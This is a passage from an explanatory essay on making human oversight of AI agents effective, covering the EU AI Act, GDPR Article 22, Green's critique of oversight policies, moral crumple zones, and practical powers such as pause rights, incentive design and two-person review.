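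Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision. Besides the booking, the supervisor must know that the sixth server is in the queue, that a restart would wipe the client's data, and what the cancel button does.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone whose attention has drifted after 300 harmless requests may lack it, even if they know about the booking. Sterz and colleagues also count a split-second decision to hit a stop button, so self-control does not require slow deliberation.

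A supervisor with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A bonus for finishing the week's maintenance would give the supervisor a reason to allow the restart.

These conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment, and much depends on how much of each is enough. Sterz and colleagues say that people have enough epistemic access if they know enough to achieve their objectives, but an employer can't work out from this how much information to provide. The conditions are more useful for identifying what a particular role lacks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, uses them this way. It recommends stimulating work and autonomy to support self-control, but accepts that designers may not be able to prevent someone with bad intentions from overseeing ineffectively.

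### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mainly covers how providers design high-risk systems. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular situation, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

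An employee who has a working stop button also needs permission to press it. That permission comes from the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also suspend use of a system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But these duties fall on the organisation, which can still decide how to organise its own staff. Neither article says that a supervisor may stop a system without asking a manager, or protects one who stops it by mistake.

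Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set these dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

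High-risk systems already in use by these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. The duty already in force is weak because its new wording does not require employers to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The agent in the server example would probably remain outside Articles 14 and 26 even after 2027. Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but under the amendments a system used solely for efficiency or automation counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety.

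Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 broadly matches their conditions, except for fitting intentions, which have little direct equivalent in the text. They also point out that the article's list mentions a system's output but not its input. This matters for situational knowledge, because a supervisor who doesn't know that the agent can't read the sales calendar has no particular reason to think about bookings. A court might treat such a gap as one of the "limitations" that a supervisor must be able to understand, but this is not explicit in the Act.

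### Data protection and weapons rules

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

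Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee give token approval to every automated decision. As the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth explains in *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. The affected person is a useful source of situational knowledge because they may be the only one who knows the missing fact.

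The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low, and that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing Article 22.

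A process can therefore fall under Article 22 even with a person at the end of it. But the case concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the court did not specify how often a reviewer must disagree with a system to count as independent. A careful reviewer would rarely disagree with an accurate system. The digital rights group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, but the article could still change.

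The US Defense Department uses a looser standard for weapons. Its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement when deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and no one has to approve each shot. This makes sense for defence against missiles, which may leave no time for approval. But the standard does not guarantee the operator any particular power once the weapon is running.

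### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that many rules requiring human oversight do more to justify bad algorithms than to correct them. He observes that governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. This protects the public only if that person can find and correct the algorithm's errors, and Green concludes from the research that people generally can't. The errors therefore remain, while the promise of oversight makes the algorithm seem safe enough to use. Vendors and agencies can also avoid accountability for the harm, because the overseer was supposed to prevent it.

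The evidence only partly supports Green's view of people's abilities. Most of the bail judges overruled their algorithm badly, but the Allegheny County call workers limited the damage from faulty scores. The claim that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems depends on what an agency would have done without them. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 harmful errors a year, supervisors catch 20 of them, and the old procedure made 50 a year. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, oversight prevents 20 errors a year. But if the agency adopted the algorithm only because oversight made it acceptable, the public suffers 80 errors a year instead of 50.

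Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

Sterz and colleagues reply that we should not dismiss human oversight before establishing what makes it effective. Studies in which people had too little information, time or power do not show that people would fail if they had enough. That is a good reason to improve the supervisor's role, but it doesn't justify a law that assumes the improvements have already happened. Green's first stage would test whether they have happened.

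Institutional review is also limited because it takes place before the agent starts work. A committee can require a stop button and test whether people use it, but it cannot know that a colleague will reserve the sixth server next Thursday, so someone must still be able to act when that happens. Green's proposal therefore works better as a check on whether the supervisor's role is credible than as a replacement for the supervisor. It would also need adapting for private companies, which do not normally seek public approval for their software.

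### The moral crumple zone

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible, so blaming supervisors for harm they lacked the power or knowledge to prevent is unfair. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people are often blamed in this way after accidents with automated systems. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

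Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators relied on a related reading, which misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe that helped set off the accident, but chose not to shut down the reactor.

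In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped warning of a stall, and the warning came back when a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus had started replacing this type of sensor, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports nonetheless concentrated on the pilots.

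Elish does not think operators always get the blame. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident attracts immediate publicity.

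These cases show that blame can fall on the wrong people, but a few well-known accidents cannot show how often this happens. Operators may also deserve some of the blame. The Uber operator in Tempe could have braked if she had been watching the road. But within days of the crash, before federal investigators had published any findings about Uber's software, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

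Supervisors seem to notice when they lack a real choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than people who had a meaningful choice. If incident logs recorded what the screen showed and how long the supervisor had to respond, investigators could assign blame more fairly.

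### The powers a supervisor needs in practice

Supervisors should be able to pause an agent without asking permission first, at least when a pause does little harm. The company could require a manager to confirm any pause longer than an hour, which would limit the harm from a mistaken pause without delaying the first response. Engineers also have to build in points where the agent can stop safely. Pausing a restart before it begins is simple, but stopping halfway through a database migration may leave records in two places.

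A supervisor's authority depends less on how much time is allowed for a decision than on what happens when that time runs out. A supervisor who needs two minutes to check the calendar has no real power over the restart if it goes ahead after 30 seconds of silence, but has full power if the agent waits for an answer. Some actions, such as closing a leaking valve, can't wait, so people have to exercise their authority earlier, when the company decides what the automatic response will be.

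Penalties can undermine a formal right to stop. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a good restart gains the company 1 unit and a harmful one loses it 20. If p is the chance that a restart is harmful, the company wants the supervisor to stop it when

20p > 1 − p,

which means when p is above about 5 per cent. Now suppose the supervisor's own reputation suffers by 3 units after a needless stop, but by only 2 after approving a harmful restart, because others share the blame for it. A supervisor who considers only that will stop the restart when 2p > 3(1 − p), or when p is above 60 per cent. Whenever the risk is between 5 and 60 per cent, the supervisor will approve a restart that the company would want stopped.

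Needless stops should still have some consequence for the supervisor, who could otherwise stop everything without penalty. The supervisor's threshold matches the company's when approving a harmful restart is 20 times as bad for the supervisor as a needless stop, the same ratio as for the company. In practice, a supervisor who makes an honest but mistaken stop should have to give no more than a short explanation.

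Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors who must file a report after overruling a system may hold back if they think they have no good justification. This could particularly discourage them from acting on situational knowledge that is hard to document, such as a remark overheard in a corridor. Asking for brief reasons for a random sample of approvals, as well as for stops, would give supervisors less reason to approve an action just to avoid explaining themselves.

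Supervisors also need access to the people who configure the agent. Otherwise, a supervisor who stops a restart because of a booking may have to do so every week, when an engineer could solve the problem by connecting the agent to the booking calendar. If the engineers refuse or have no time, the supervisor needs to be able to go to someone senior enough to decide.

Supervisors would have a larger power if they had a say over whether the company keeps using the agent. Article 14 would let them decline to use a system in a particular situation, but it does not give them a vote on its general use. Yet they may be the first to notice that the agent's mistakes are becoming more frequent. A company could agree in advance that if supervisors stop three times as many actions as usual in a week, the agent must ask for approval before every action until someone has reviewed the cause. The manager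 who bought the agent has an interest in keeping it, so someone else should do the review. Supervisors may have an interest in getting rid of it, for instance if it threatens their jobs, so a right to trigger a review seems better than a veto.

### Limits on the supervisor's discretion

More authority can also let supervisors do more damage. The operators at Three Mile Island were allowed to switch off the emergency pumps but didn't have the information to know that they shouldn't. Full authority did not help most of the bail judges either. Supervisors may use their authority to discriminate. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrules it when it ranks people of colour highly.

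One way to limit such harm is to let supervisors pause an action on their own but require a second person's agreement before they replace it. A supervisor acting alone could then pause the sixth restart but not order the agent to wipe another server instead. This works well when doing nothing is fairly harmless, but badly for welfare payments, because a family may be unable to pay its rent during a pause, and a biased supervisor can discriminate just by pausing.

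Records can help the company detect such bias. If a supervisor holds 30 of 200 payments to one group and 10 of 200 to another, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The groups' applications might still differ in relevant ways, so someone has to read the cases before drawing a conclusion. The company can measure inconsistency by giving two supervisors the same cases without telling either what the other decided.

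The AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from some remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border work. If each person wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent of false matches. But if each also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true matches, at least one will reject 19 per cent of true matches. The rule suits decisions in which a false match does far more harm than a missed one. As with pairs of automated monitors, the protection is weaker if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

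The right amount of discretion therefore depends on what the supervisor knows and how much harm a pause does. The case for letting the supervisor stop the sixth restart is strong, because the booking is specific, anyone can check it afterwards, and an hour's delay does little harm. A general feeling that an applicant is dishonest has none of these advantages.

### Do supervisors have these powers?

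There is little direct evidence on whether people assigned to oversee AI systems have these powers. Most surveys and interviews about agents concern developers who run their own. The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, set their agents' limits themselves. An employee who oversees a system that another department bought may have much less control. In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case that the algorithm had marked as mandatory. Overseers may also be short of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green telling the Financial Times, in remarks about Google's Gmail, that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

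A survey could ask supervisors about the last time they wanted to stop a system, including whether they needed permission, how long it took and what happened to them afterwards. This would reveal more than asking whether they have the authority to stop one, because most would probably repeat the official policy. Companies could also run an unannounced drill in which a harmless test agent misbehaves. If most people spend ten minutes trying to reach a manager before stopping the agent, even though the policy lets anyone stop it immediately, they don't have that authority in practice.
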